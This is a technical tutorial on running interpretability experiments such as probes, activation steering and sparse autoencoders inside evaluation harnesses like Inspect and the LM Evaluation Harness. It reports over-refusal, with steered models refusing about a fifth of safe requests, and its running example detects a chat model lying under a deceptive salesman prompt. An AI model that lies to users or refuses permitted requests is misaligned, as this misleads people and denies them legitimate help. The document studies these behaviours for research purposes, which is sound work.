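# Running interpretability experiments inside language model evaluation harnesses

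## What an evaluation harness passes to a model, and what interpretability needs

An evaluation harness is software that runs a language model on a set of tasks, scores the answers and logs the results. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the model between the prompt and the reply. Researchers in evaluation and interpretability often study related questions, such as whether a model lies, but their tools developed separately. Harness developers designed theirs for models that take text and return text. Interpretability researchers also need to read or change the numbers the model computes in between, or calculate how the output depends on them. Work that uses only a model's inputs and outputs is called black-box, while work that also uses its weights, activations or gradients (all explained below) is called white-box.

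Two of the most widely used open harnesses are the LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. According to the institute's *Inspect* overview, Inspect includes over 200 ready-made evaluations and supports over 20 kinds of model service.

### One question through Inspect

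An example task on the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* page has a dataset, a solver, and a scorer. The dataset holds one sample, with the input "What is the capital of France?" and the target "Paris". The solver is the code that produces an answer, and the scorer is the code that grades it.

Inspect first turns the sample into a task state, an object that holds the chat history and, after the model has been called, the model's output. The history starts as one user message containing the question. The solver takes this state, works on it and returns it. Some solvers rewrite the prompt or run an agent through many steps. This task uses `generate()`, whose one-line body, reproduced in the UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* guide, passes the state to a function that calls the model.

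The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model* reference sets out a fixed form for the call. It takes the messages, a list of tools the model may use, a directive on which tool to prefer, and a configuration object with the sampling settings, and it returns a `ModelOutput` object. A component called a model provider translates this standard request into the form that a particular kind of model or server expects. The institute's *Model APIs* guide explains that a developer adds a provider by writing a Python class whose `generate` method accepts the same inputs and returns a `ModelOutput`. For a commercial model, the method builds a web request, sends it and unpacks the reply. For a local model, it splits the messages into tokens (the word fragments that language models work on), runs the model on the researcher's own hardware and joins the new tokens back into text.

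Suppose the reply is "The capital of France is Paris". Inspect appends it to the chat history and stores the `ModelOutput` in the state, then passes the state and the target to the scorer. This task uses `match()`, which by default checks whether the reply ends with the target. A similar scorer, `includes()`, checks whether the target appears anywhere in the reply. Its source code, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* guide, does little more than search the answer's text for the target string. Inspect scores a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, and averages these scores to get the accuracy.

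Finally, Inspect writes a log of each sample's input, output, target and score in JSON. Every model call has its own entry, called a `ModelEvent` in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event* reference, with the messages, settings and output. According to the institute's *Log Files* guide, Inspect also keeps the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that fails.

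### What the call can carry

Inspect's configuration object has about forty fields. They control how randomly the model picks each token, when it stops, how long it reasons and how many times Inspect retries a failed request. No field specifies a layer of the model, a vector to add to its computation, or a function to run inside it.

The output contains the reply, the reason the model stopped, token counts and the time taken. The only information about the model's computation in the standard fields is the log probabilities. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it produced and to up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position. Seven providers can return them for the reply, but only the provider for vLLM, an open-source engine that serves models fast by batching many requests together, can return them for the prompt.

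Inspect does allow some extra data to pass in both directions. A request can include arbitrary additional fields in `extra_body`, though only for OpenAI, vLLM and one other engine, and a `ModelOutput` has a free-form `metadata` dictionary. Some of Inspect's local providers already use that dictionary to return activations, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* guide describes.

Other harnesses work in much the same way. In EvalScope's *Custom Model Evaluation* guide, a developer again writes a class whose `generate` method returns a `ModelOutput`. Hugging Face's *Model's Output* reference describes the response object in its harness, Lighteval, which can also hold logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. However, logits are the model's final output and contain nothing from earlier layers.

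The design suits commercial APIs because companies sell a model's responses and keep its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, on their own servers. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, a customer sends a conversation and receives a response, and nothing else is exchanged. A harness that needs only this exchange can run the same task on any vendor's model, or on a local one, if the user changes one name on the command line. An Inspect provider's optional methods also suit these APIs, since they recognize rate-limit errors, detect a rejected API key and cap the number of simultaneous connections.

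Some of these interfaces have become more restrictive during 2026. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic's API has rejected the three main sampling settings (temperature, top-p and top-k) since the version released on October 21, so Inspect no longer passes them. In its *Using GPT-6* guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers cannot turn it off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so evaluations of those two models have to rely on text alone.

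### Inside the model

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights Meta has published, the vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer updates them in two steps. Attention brings in information from the token itself and those before it, and a small network known as an MLP then processes each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic for one token is:

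h ← h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Each step reads the running vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities and picks the next token. The computation from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model repeats it for every token it generates, so an answer of 50 tokens involves roughly 1,600 residual-stream activations, or about 6.5 million numbers, and a standard generate call discards them all.

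A gradient measures how much one number would change if others changed slightly. The number might be the logit for "Paris", and the others might be the 4,096 entries of h or the model's weights. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and uses intermediate values saved in memory during the forward pass. Software for answering prompts normally doesn't save these values.

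Researchers often use hooks to access h. PyTorch, the Python library in which most open models run, lets a programmer attach a function to a component of the model, such as layer 16. Whenever that layer finishes, PyTorch calls the function with the layer's output. The function can save a copy of the output or return a different vector, which the later layers then use instead.

### A lie detector for a chat model

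The running example is an experiment with a lie-detection probe. A chat model answers factual questions under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The researcher uses one version of the prompt to request honest answers and another to give the model a reason to deceive, for instance by casting it as a salesman with a faulty car to sell. The researcher wants to know whether the lies can be detected from the model's activations.

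A harness can already do much of this by sending the model the questions, collecting its answers and marking the false ones. But a false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie, so the researcher keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly under the honest prompt.

What the harness lacks is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation. A linear probe computes

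score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a learned vector of the same length as h, and w·h multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products. The learned number b shifts the result, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits w and b on activations from answers already labeled honest or dishonest, then runs the probe on the tokens of new answers and averages the scores. A good result shows that the activations at that layer contain information that goes along with lying. It doesn't show that the model makes any use of that information, and a probe that has only seen salesmen may have learned to recognize sales talk.

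Steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects behavior. A hook replaces h with

h' = h + αv

during the run, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. One common choice for v is the average activation over honest answers minus the average over dishonest ones. If the model lies less often with the vector added, the direction has some influence on lying. A large α can also garble everything else the model writes, so the researcher needs ordinary benchmark scores for the steered model as well, and that is work for a harness.

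Activation patching is more precise about location. The researcher runs a question under the honest prompt, saves the activation for one token at one layer, and copies it into the corresponding place in a run under the deceptive prompt. Let m be the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the false one. The effect of the patch is then

(m_patched − m_deceptive) / (m_honest − m_deceptive)

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the honest preference. A map of the whole model takes a separate run for each layer and token. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together, by multiplying the difference between the honest and deceptive activations by the gradient of m. It is much cheaper, but it is only an approximation, and it needs a backward pass.

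A probe and a steering vector both require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands or even millions. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where the W's and b's are learned, f lists the strengths of the features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is a reconstruction of h. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalizes the use of many features at once. Some features turn out to match concepts that people recognize, and in this experiment the researcher would look for ones that are active mainly during lies.

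An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into it. The researcher takes h from the chat model's answer, puts it in place of a token in the oracle's prompt, and asks in English whether the speaker is being truthful. The oracle produces an answer in ordinary text, which the researcher has to check against known cases, as with any other model's output.

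### Four levels of access

For someone writing the software, these experiments differ mainly in what they require of the running model.

| Access | What the code has to do | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Copy h out during a forward pass | Training and applying a probe; finding SAE features; collecting input for an activation oracle |
| Writing activations | Replace h before the next layer uses it | Steering; activation patching, which also reads; changing an SAE feature; inserting h into an oracle |
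| Gradients | Run a backward pass | Attribution patching; finding the input words that most influenced an answer |
| Weights | Inspect or change the model's parameters | Fine-tuning (further training), with safety tests before and after; removing parts of the model |

The levels aren't strictly ordered. Fitting a probe, for example, requires gradients only for the probe itself, so stored activations are enough.

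*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) covers the access a developer should grant to outside evaluators and divides it differently, into four levels: black-box, grey-box (limited access to internals such as activations or token probabilities), de facto white-box (running arbitrary processes on the model without being able to copy it) and full white-box. These levels are useful for negotiating permissions but too coarse for software design. They put sparse autoencoders and steering vectors together in the grey-box level, although a sparse autoencoder can work from saved activations and steering has to intervene while the model runs.

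Tlaie and Farrell also argue for going beyond black-box tests. They say that a model's behavior varies with its deployment and that no outside test can cover every possible output, whereas direct inspection could reveal harmful capabilities regardless of deployment. Their criticism of black-box tests is convincing, but their claim for direct inspection is too strong, because activations also come from particular prompts, and a probe can miss a lie in a setting unlike those in its training data. Access to internals does provide a second kind of evidence about the same answer.

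Even a researcher with the Llama weights on a local disk, who in principle has every level of access, gets only text from a standard generate call. Researchers usually work around this by writing a separate script for the white-box part of the experiment. If that script formats the conversation differently from the harness, or samples a different answer, the probe reads activations from a different text than the one the scorer grades.

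Running the evaluation and the interpretability work in one framework would remove that source of error, and the log could keep each probe score next to the answer it belongs to. But the harness works with many models because its call is so narrow that any vendor can support it, and fast engines get much of their speed from code that makes hooks hard to add. Can one framework run both kinds of experiment, and how much would that slow runs, increase storage and limit the choice of models?

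## Reading activations through Inspect's local model providers

Inspect has seven built-in providers for running open models on a researcher's own hardware. Three of them, Hugging Face, nnterp and TransformerLens, give some access to activations. They load the model with PyTorch into the same Python process as Inspect, so other code in that process can access the model's tensors. The other four exchange requests and replies with a separate server, much as they would with a commercial API.

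### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face provider runs models through Transformers, the company's library of PyTorch implementations of open models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, one extra argument makes it return activations:

```
inspect eval truth.py --model hf/meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct \
    -M hidden_states=true
```

Each `ModelOutput` then has the activations in `metadata["hidden_states"]`. Transformers produces them as tensors, and Inspect converts them to nested lists so that it can write them to its JSON log. The first index is the generation step and the second is the layer.

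The first step is much larger than the others because the model processes all the prompt's tokens, which are known in advance, in one forward pass. This pass also gives the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In each layer, attention represents each token by two vectors, called its key and value. These don't change when later tokens are added, since a token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so Transformers saves them in a cache. The next forward pass therefore needs to process only the newly chosen token, using the cached keys and values for the rest.

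If a prompt has 60 tokens and the reply has 50, `hidden_states[0][16]` holds 60 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 4,096 numbers, and `hidden_states[1][16]` to `hidden_states[49][16]` hold one activation each. There are 109 activations for 110 tokens because the model stops without processing the last token it generates.

The layer index is easy to get wrong because the list has 33 entries for a model with 32 layers. Entry 0 is the vector the model looks up for each token before the first layer, so entry 16 is the output of the sixteenth layer, which is layer 15 in PyTorch's zero-based numbering. In Llama models, the final entry has also gone through the last normalization, a rescaling step, so its values aren't directly comparable with those of the other layers.

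The option has no setting for selecting particular layers or tokens. It returns activations for all of them, nearly 15 million numbers for this one exchange, so logs soon become very large. But the activations come from the same run as the graded reply, so differences in formatting or sampling can't cause a mismatch between them.

Inspect works on many samples at once, and the provider also collects up to 32 of their `generate` calls into a batch, which the model processes together. If no new call arrives for two seconds, the provider runs a smaller batch. A researcher can change the limit with `max_connections`, and may have to lower it if the batch doesn't fit in GPU memory. The two-second wait is trivial in a question-answering task with thousands of samples, but it would add about 40 seconds to the run of a single agent that makes 20 model calls one after another.

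The prompts in a batch usually differ in length, so Transformers adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. It also keeps generating until the longest reply is complete. A sample's list of activations may therefore include positions or steps that aren't part of its conversation. Before training a probe, it is worth comparing the size of the list with the number of tokens in the prompt and reply.

### Two bugs fixed in late 2026

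Anyone who reuses older results should check which version of Inspect produced them. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect reports that the Hugging Face and nnterp providers wrote `None` to the log in place of the activations until version 0.3.263, released on September 3, 2026. Solvers and scorers could still read the tensors during the run, but with batching on, the Hugging Face provider gave every sample the activations of its whole batch. A scorer that took the first row would have graded most samples on another sample's activations, with no error message. Version 0.3.263 gives each sample its own activations. It also returns them as nested lists instead of tensors, so older scorers have to convert them back with `torch.tensor()`.

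Version 0.3.277, released on October 6, fixed another batching problem in the Hugging Face provider. When requests for different models or generation settings arrived together, the provider ran them all with the model and settings of the first request. A researcher comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy in one run could have been comparing the model with itself. UK AISI lists no further changes to the three providers up to version 0.3.287, released at the end of October.

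The provider itself is much older. It already appears under version 0.3.7 in a copy of Inspect's early changelog at Safety CLI, a software security service. According to Safety CLI, `ModelOutput` gained its `metadata` field just after version 0.3.44, so activations have been stored there only since then.

### A probe as a scorer

Inspect doesn't include a scorer for probes, but a short one is enough for the lie-detection experiment. The scorer below loads a trained probe from a file and applies it to the reply (imports omitted):

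```python
@scorer(metrics=[mean()])
def lie_probe(path: str, layer: int = 16):
    w, b = torch.load(path)

    async def score(state: TaskState, target: Target):
        steps = state.output.metadata["hidden_states"][1:]
        h = torch.stack([
            torch.tensor(s[layer]).reshape(-1, len(w))[-1]
            for s in steps
        ])
        return Score(value=torch.sigmoid(h @ w + b).mean().item())

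    return score
```

A task can use this scorer alongside `match()`, and the log then has both scores for each answer. The log also has the activations, so the `inspect score` command can apply a different probe to a finished run without loading the model again.

The `[1:]` skips the prompt, so there is nothing to average if the model generated only one token, as it may in a multiple-choice task that limits the reply to a single letter. In that case, the natural choice is the activation at the last position of step 0, from which the model predicted the letter.

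In tasks with several turns, `state.output` contains only the latest reply. The activations from earlier calls are in their `ModelEvent` entries. The activations from the first step of the last call also cover the whole conversation up to that point, including the model's own earlier replies, except for anything the chat template (the model's rule for formatting a conversation) leaves out.

This is as far as the built-in Hugging Face provider goes. It can return activations, but it has no argument for changing them.

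### nnterp

nnterp is a library for interpretability research by Clément Dumas. It builds on nnsight, another Python library, which lets a researcher's code read and change a PyTorch model's internals as the model runs. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, starts from a practical problem. Transformers keeps the layers of GPT-2 in `model.transformer.h` and those of Llama in `model.model.layers`, so code written for one model fails on the other. nnterp leaves Hugging Face's implementation as it is and puts a common set of names on top. Every model then has a list called `layers`, in which each layer contains a `self_attn` and an `mlp`, followed by `ln_final` for the last normalization and `lm_head` for the conversion to logits.

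nnterp also hides differences in what the layers return. Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple (a short Python sequence) containing a tensor, but since version 4.54 of Transformers they have returned the tensor itself. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Existing code would use `output[0]` to take the tensor out of the tuple, but when the output is a tensor that holds a batch, the same expression selects the first sample and drops the rest. In nnterp, `model.layers_output[15]` is always the tensor.

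A researcher can also change activations by assigning a new value to the same expression, `model.layers_output[15]`, or by calling `model.steer` with a layer, a steering vector v and a factor α, which replaces h with h + αv as in the previous section. The library also has functions for skipping layers, copying activations from one prompt into another, and applying the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into token probabilities to show what the model would predict at that depth.

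When it loads a model, nnterp checks that the components return tensors of the expected shape, that changing an activation changes the output, and that skipping layers doesn't let information flow from later tokens to earlier ones. If the user has requested access to attention probabilities (the weights that tokens give to one another), it also checks that these add up to 1. The checks detected the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day of its release. Dumas calls them sanity checks, and subtle errors can still get through, particularly in the access to attention probabilities, which depends on variable names inside Hugging Face's code.

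The paper's figures for model coverage vary. Its abstract gives more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families, a later section gives 21 families, and an appendix lists 26 model classes that Dumas tested. The list includes Llama, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen 2 and 3, Phi-3, GLM-4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Access to attention probabilities was unfinished for four of the classes, including gpt-oss. A researcher can add another model by listing its component names in a `RenameConfig` object, then run nnterp's tests on it locally.

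The Inspect provider exposes only a little of this. A user selects it with `--model nnterp/` followed by the model's name, and `-M hidden_states=true` again puts activations in the output's metadata. Other arguments set the GPU and the numerical precision, which is float16 by default, and Inspect passes any arguments it doesn't recognize to nnterp's model class. The nnterp documentation lists `enable_attention_probs` among that class's options, so a user can turn it on from the command line, but it requires a slower attention implementation, and there is no documented way for the provider to return the result. The provider also has no argument for a steering vector.

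For an experiment that only reads the residual stream, the nnterp provider adds little to the Hugging Face provider apart from the checks. It makes more sense for a researcher who already uses nnterp for analysis and wants to run the evaluation on the same model class. Gradients would require more work with either provider. Dumas's *nnterp*, the page for version 1.3.0 of the package, lists helper functions for gradients as the first wanted feature and vLLM support as the second.

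### TransformerLens

TransformerLens, by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, takes the opposite approach. Its main class, `HookedTransformer`, reimplements the transformer with a named hook point at each stage of the computation. The hook points have the same names in every model.

Inspect can't create such a model from its name alone, because the hooks are Python functions that the researcher has to write and attach first. The user builds the model in a script and passes the finished object to Inspect:

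```python
tl_model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
tl_model.add_hook("blocks.6.hook_resid_post",
                  lambda h, hook: h + 4 * v, is_permanent=True)

eval("truth.py", model="transformer_lens/gpt2-steered", model_args={
    "tl_model": tl_model,
    "tl_generate_args": {"max_new_tokens": 50, "do_sample": False},
})
```

Here the hook adds a steering vector `v`, prepared beforehand, to the output of GPT-2's seventh layer. Inspect runs the task as usual, and every answer comes from the steered model. This is the only one of the three providers with a documented way to change activations during an evaluation.

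It also has the most restrictions. `inspect eval` can't start the run because a command line can't pass a Python object. The name after `transformer_lens/` is only a label and doesn't affect which model runs, so an incorrect label will put the wrong model name in the log. The provider also doesn't support tool calling, which most agentic tasks need for actions such as running shell commands, editing files or searching the web. It can still run question answering and other text-only tasks.

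Reading activations is possible but takes some bookkeeping. The provider has no `hidden_states` option, so a hook has to store the activations. The hook receives a tensor with no label showing which sample it came from. The simplest solution is to have Inspect run one sample at a time, which is slow.

Dumas criticizes TransformerLens for requiring manual work for each new architecture, differing slightly in its numerical results from the original models, and lacking architecture-specific optimizations. Newer versions address some of these problems with `TransformerBridge`, a class that adds TransformerLens's usual hook points to Hugging Face's own implementation. Inspect's documentation still mentions only `HookedTransformer`, so anyone passing in a bridge should first test it on a few samples.

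### Comparing the three providers

| | Hugging Face | nnterp | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | All layers, with one argument | Hidden states, with one argument | Through the user's own hooks |
| Writing | No option | In the library, but not through the provider | Through the user's own hooks |
| Tool calling | No restriction documented | No restriction documented | Not supported |
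| Command line | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models | Most language models in Transformers | 26 tested classes, and others with a custom configuration | Those with a TransformerLens implementation |

The Hugging Face provider supports the widest range of models. Since version 0.3.245, released on July 8, 2026, users can choose a different Transformers class to load the model, which adds support for the Mistral 3 series and other models that accept images as well as text. The provider can also load weights from a local folder, such as those of a model the researcher has fine-tuned.

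None of the three is fast. The UK AI Security Institute describes its vLLM provider as "generally much faster" than the Hugging Face one, but gives no figure. Dumas says that nnterp adds very little to the running time of nnsight, which was at least as fast as TransformerLens in tests by nnsight's own developers. Those tests compared interpretability libraries with each other, so they don't show how much slower these are than vLLM. The difference hardly matters for a few hundred short questions to an 8-billion-parameter model, but it can make experiments with long agentic tasks or much larger models impractical.

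Researchers have often dealt with this by generating answers in vLLM and then running the text through Transformers to collect activations. *vLLM-Lens*, a LessWrong post, describes this routine as slow and inflexible and introduces a plug-in that works inside vLLM. The plug-in, packaged as *vLLM-lens*, registers itself as an Inspect provider when installed.

### A custom provider for steering

A researcher who wants to steer a model from the command line can write a provider for the purpose. Following the steps that the UK AI Security Institute sets out, this means writing a subclass of `ModelAPI` and a short function, marked with `@modelapi(name="steered")`, that returns the class. The constructor receives everything the user sets with `-M`. It could load a Hugging Face model and a steering vector, then attach a hook that adds the vector at the chosen layer. The command would be:

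```
inspect eval truth.py --model steered/meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct \
    -M vector=honesty.pt -M layer=15 -M strength=4
```

The task doesn't have to change, and the same approach solves some of the problems with reading activations. The provider could return one layer instead of 33, or apply the probe itself and return only the scores. If the developer records the raw request and response for each call, a filter function can keep large values out of the log.

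Settings that vary between samples are harder to pass, because `-M` arguments apply to the whole run. A custom provider can instead read the vector or strength for each call from the `extra_body` field. nnterp's `steer` function accepts a batch index, so it can apply different vectors to samples in the same batch.

The developer of a custom provider also takes over work that the built-in providers do. Batching is part of the Hugging Face provider's code, so a simple custom provider handles one call at a time. `generate` is asynchronous, so a long PyTorch computation placed directly inside it blocks the rest of Inspect until it finishes, unless the developer moves it to a separate thread. To support tool calls, the developer has to write code that adds the tool definitions to the prompt and recognizes a call in the reply. A subclass of the Hugging Face provider would inherit most of this,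 but it would depend on internal code that Inspect's developers can change in any release.

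## Running standard benchmarks on a steered model

Many steering experiments don't need a custom provider. If the same vector applies to every question, a researcher can attach a hook once, when the model loads, without changing the benchmark. The harness then sends prompts and grades replies as usual, with every reply coming from the steered model. The hooked TransformerLens model in the previous section worked this way, but the researcher had to build it in a Python script. The LM Evaluation Harness has a model type for steered models that runs from the command line and takes a file describing the intervention.

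### An outside contribution

A user of the harness, AMindToThink on GitHub, wrote the first version. Their January 2025 pull request (a proposed code change), *Easily evaluate models steered by SAEs*, added a model type named `sae_steered_beta`. It took a model name and the path to a CSV file in which each row listed an SAE, the index of one of its features and a strength. The only row in the example file gave a strength of 240 to a feature for dogs, number 12082 in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

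Each feature's direction is its column in the SAE's output matrix W₂. The hook added 240 times the dog feature's column to h at every token. The feature's highest recorded activation was about 125, so this was a strong intervention.

`sae_steered_beta` worked only for tasks that the harness scores by log-likelihood. In these tasks the model doesn't write an answer. The harness gives it the question followed by each possible answer in turn, and calculates

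log P(answer | question) = Σₜ log P(aₜ | question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the answer's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. This is enough for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but not for math problems with written solutions or for a conversation in which the model might lie. AMindToThink also hadn't implemented conditional steering, which applies a vector only to some prompts, so the dog feature was equally strong in every question.

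In a trial on MMLU's 100 abstract algebra questions, the steered model got 34% right and the unsteered model 30%. The standard error was nearly 5 percentage points and random guessing would get 25%, so the trial showed little beyond the fact that the code ran. EleutherAI then extended the work and released its own version in March 2025.

### The `steered` model type

According to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), the documentation for version 0.4.12, the current model type is called `steered` and accepts two kinds of file. The first is a PyTorch file with ready-made vectors. For the honesty vector `v` from the lie-detection experiment, a researcher could create one like this:

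```python
torch.save({
    "layers.15": {
        "steering_vector": v.reshape(1, 4096),
        "bias": torch.zeros(1, 4096),
        "steering_coefficient": 4,
        "action": "add",
    },
}, "honesty.pt")
```

The key `layers.15` names the hook point, which is the component whose output the harness changes, in this case the sixteenth layer. The `add` action is ordinary steering with the coefficient as α, and the bias is zero because plain addition doesn't need one. Since the file is a dictionary of hook points, one run can steer several layers, each with its own vector.

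The second kind of file is a CSV, as in the pull request, with columns for the SAE, the hook point, the feature's index, the coefficient and the action. The harness itself loads the SAE, using either the sparsify or SAELens library, and extracts the vector. EleutherAI's sample CSV names an SAE for Pythia 70M, but its sample command uses the PyTorch file with Pythia 160M. Anyone who uses the sample CSV with Pythia 160M will get an error, because that model's activations have 768 entries and Pythia 70M's have 512.

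The command for the honesty vector would be:

```
lm_eval --model steered \
    --model_args pretrained=meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,steer_path=honesty.pt \
    --tasks mmlu,gsm8k \
    --log_samples --output_path results
```

EleutherAI states that local models can run all of the harness's task types, including those that require generating text. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with written solutions, is a text-generation task. But the `steered` type works only with Hugging Face models and can't use the harness's much faster vLLM backend.

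### Measuring side effects

This design is well suited to finding a steering vector's side effects because the harness includes over 60 academic benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks. The researcher gets the baseline by running the same tasks with `--model hf` and no steering file. Both runs use the same prompts and scoring rules.

The `--log_samples` option saves the individual responses, which allows a comparison question by question. Suppose that steering corrects g wrong answers and spoils l right ones, out of n questions. The change in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

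Δ = (g − l)/n, SE ≈ √(g + l)/n

If steering corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and spoils 40, accuracy rises by 2 points with a standard error of 1 point. Treating the two runs as independent samples would give a standard error of about 2 points for a model near 50% accuracy, and the researcher might miss a real effect. Another run with a random vector of the same norm as v helps separate the effect of v's direction from the effect of any disturbance of that size.

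*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) compares steering with fine-tuning partly by counting changed answers. Its method selects SAE features automatically by running the model on a few thousand benchmark questions and correlating each feature's activation on the generated tokens with whether the answer was correct. One version, CorrSteer-A, picks the most positively correlated feature in each layer. It sets each feature's coefficient to its average activation on correctly answered questions, then adds the resulting vectors during new runs.

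On Gemma 2 2B, CorrSteer-A raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, nearly the same as the 55.8% from fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues also report a side effect ratio, the share of changed answers that became incorrect, of 0.21 for steering and 0.41 for fine-tuning. Their web article, also called *CorrSteer* (2025), reports 879 changed answers for steering and 2,724 for fine-tuning. These figures imply that steering made roughly 185 correct answers incorrect, compared with roughly 1,100 for fine-tuning.

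That is a large difference, but the ratio and the count aren't independent evidence. When two methods produce the same net gain, the one that changes fewer answers must also turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones. Results on other tasks were less favorable. On GSM8K, CorrSteer-A lowered average accuracy from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs, so some runs must have gone very badly. A version that tests each feature on validation questions and drops the unhelpful ones scored 53.1%, close to the unsteered model.

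Cho and colleagues' controls are harder to interpret. MMLU accuracy was 6.3% with randomly chosen features and 6.2% with features chosen from shuffled correctness labels. Guessing would give 25%, so the controls probably stopped the model from producing valid answers at all. Cho and colleagues take the low scores as confirmation that their selection finds real structure in the task, but almost any less damaging choice of features would have done better than these controls. In a more useful test, they removed the features related to formatting and kept those related to meaning. Accuracy was still 55.1%, which suggests that tidier answers explain only a small part of the gain.

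The article's test of steering strength gives the most useful result for choosing benchmarks. The test targeted refusal of harmful requests, again on Gemma 2 2B. The method's default strength is 1.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
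| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At the default strength, the model refused more than a fifth of safe requests, although Cho and colleagues describe over-refusal as low. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, falling by only 2.3 points even at double strength, where they believe the model had become incoherent. A multiple-choice test requires only a single letter from the model, so it can miss severe damage to longer text. Anyone testing a steering vector should include at least one task with written answers and some harmless requests.

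### Side effects on social behavior

Two larger studies also found that the choice of benchmark largely determines which side effects appear. For the benchmark *SteeringSafety*, first released as SteeringControl, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured the effects on 18 datasets, including tests of reasoning, morality, political views and social behavior.

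They calculated two numbers for each combination of model, method and target. If y is the original score on a dataset and y′ the score after steering, both between 0 and 1, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 when the maximum is 1 counts as 0.5. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes outside the behavior being steered. Because it squares the changes, it counts unintended improvements as well as losses.

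Steering affected social behavior the most, which included sycophancy (agreeing with the user uncritically) and attempts to prolong the conversation. Scores in this area fell by up to 76%. Steering against refusal also reduced scores on a test of commonsense morality by up to 26%. Reasoning was almost unaffected, with entanglement below 2% for every steering target, so a researcher who ran only reasoning benchmarks would have missed nearly all of these effects.

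The low figure for reasoning may be partly due to how Siu and colleagues chose their settings. They searched over layers and steering strengths, and discarded any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities too far on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Vectors from other projects may not have gone through such a filter, so they still need their own reasoning tests.

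Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They averaged eleven measures of side effects, including MMLU, math, instruction following and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). On the larger model, the activation steering method A-PSR raised the score for expressing the target concept by 1.30 on a 0-to-2 scale, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. No activation steering method beat a good prompt at expressing the target concept without causing more side effects overall.

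The average gives each measure equal weight, which may not match a researcher's priorities. But the comparison with prompting is easy to repeat in a harness. For the honesty vector, the researcher would run the same benchmarks on the unsteered model with a prompt asking for honest answers. If the prompt works as well and reduces accuracy less, the vector may still be scientifically interesting, but there is little reason to deploy it.

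### One intervention per run

The `steered` type reads one file at the start and applies it throughout the run. The file has no field for specifying which samples, turns or tokens to steer, which rules out several methods from these studies. CorrSteer, for example, starts steering only at the last prompt token. It would otherwise fit the file format, since it uses one vector per layer.

Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering. Their gate compares the prompt's activations with a stored vector using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and steers only when the similarity exceeds a threshold. For steering against refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to that of the filtered version. It did worse for bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to calibrate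 the gate, so the gate triggered steering too often. Since a gate's performance depends on the task, it is worth testing on standard benchmarks, but the harness's file has no place to define one.

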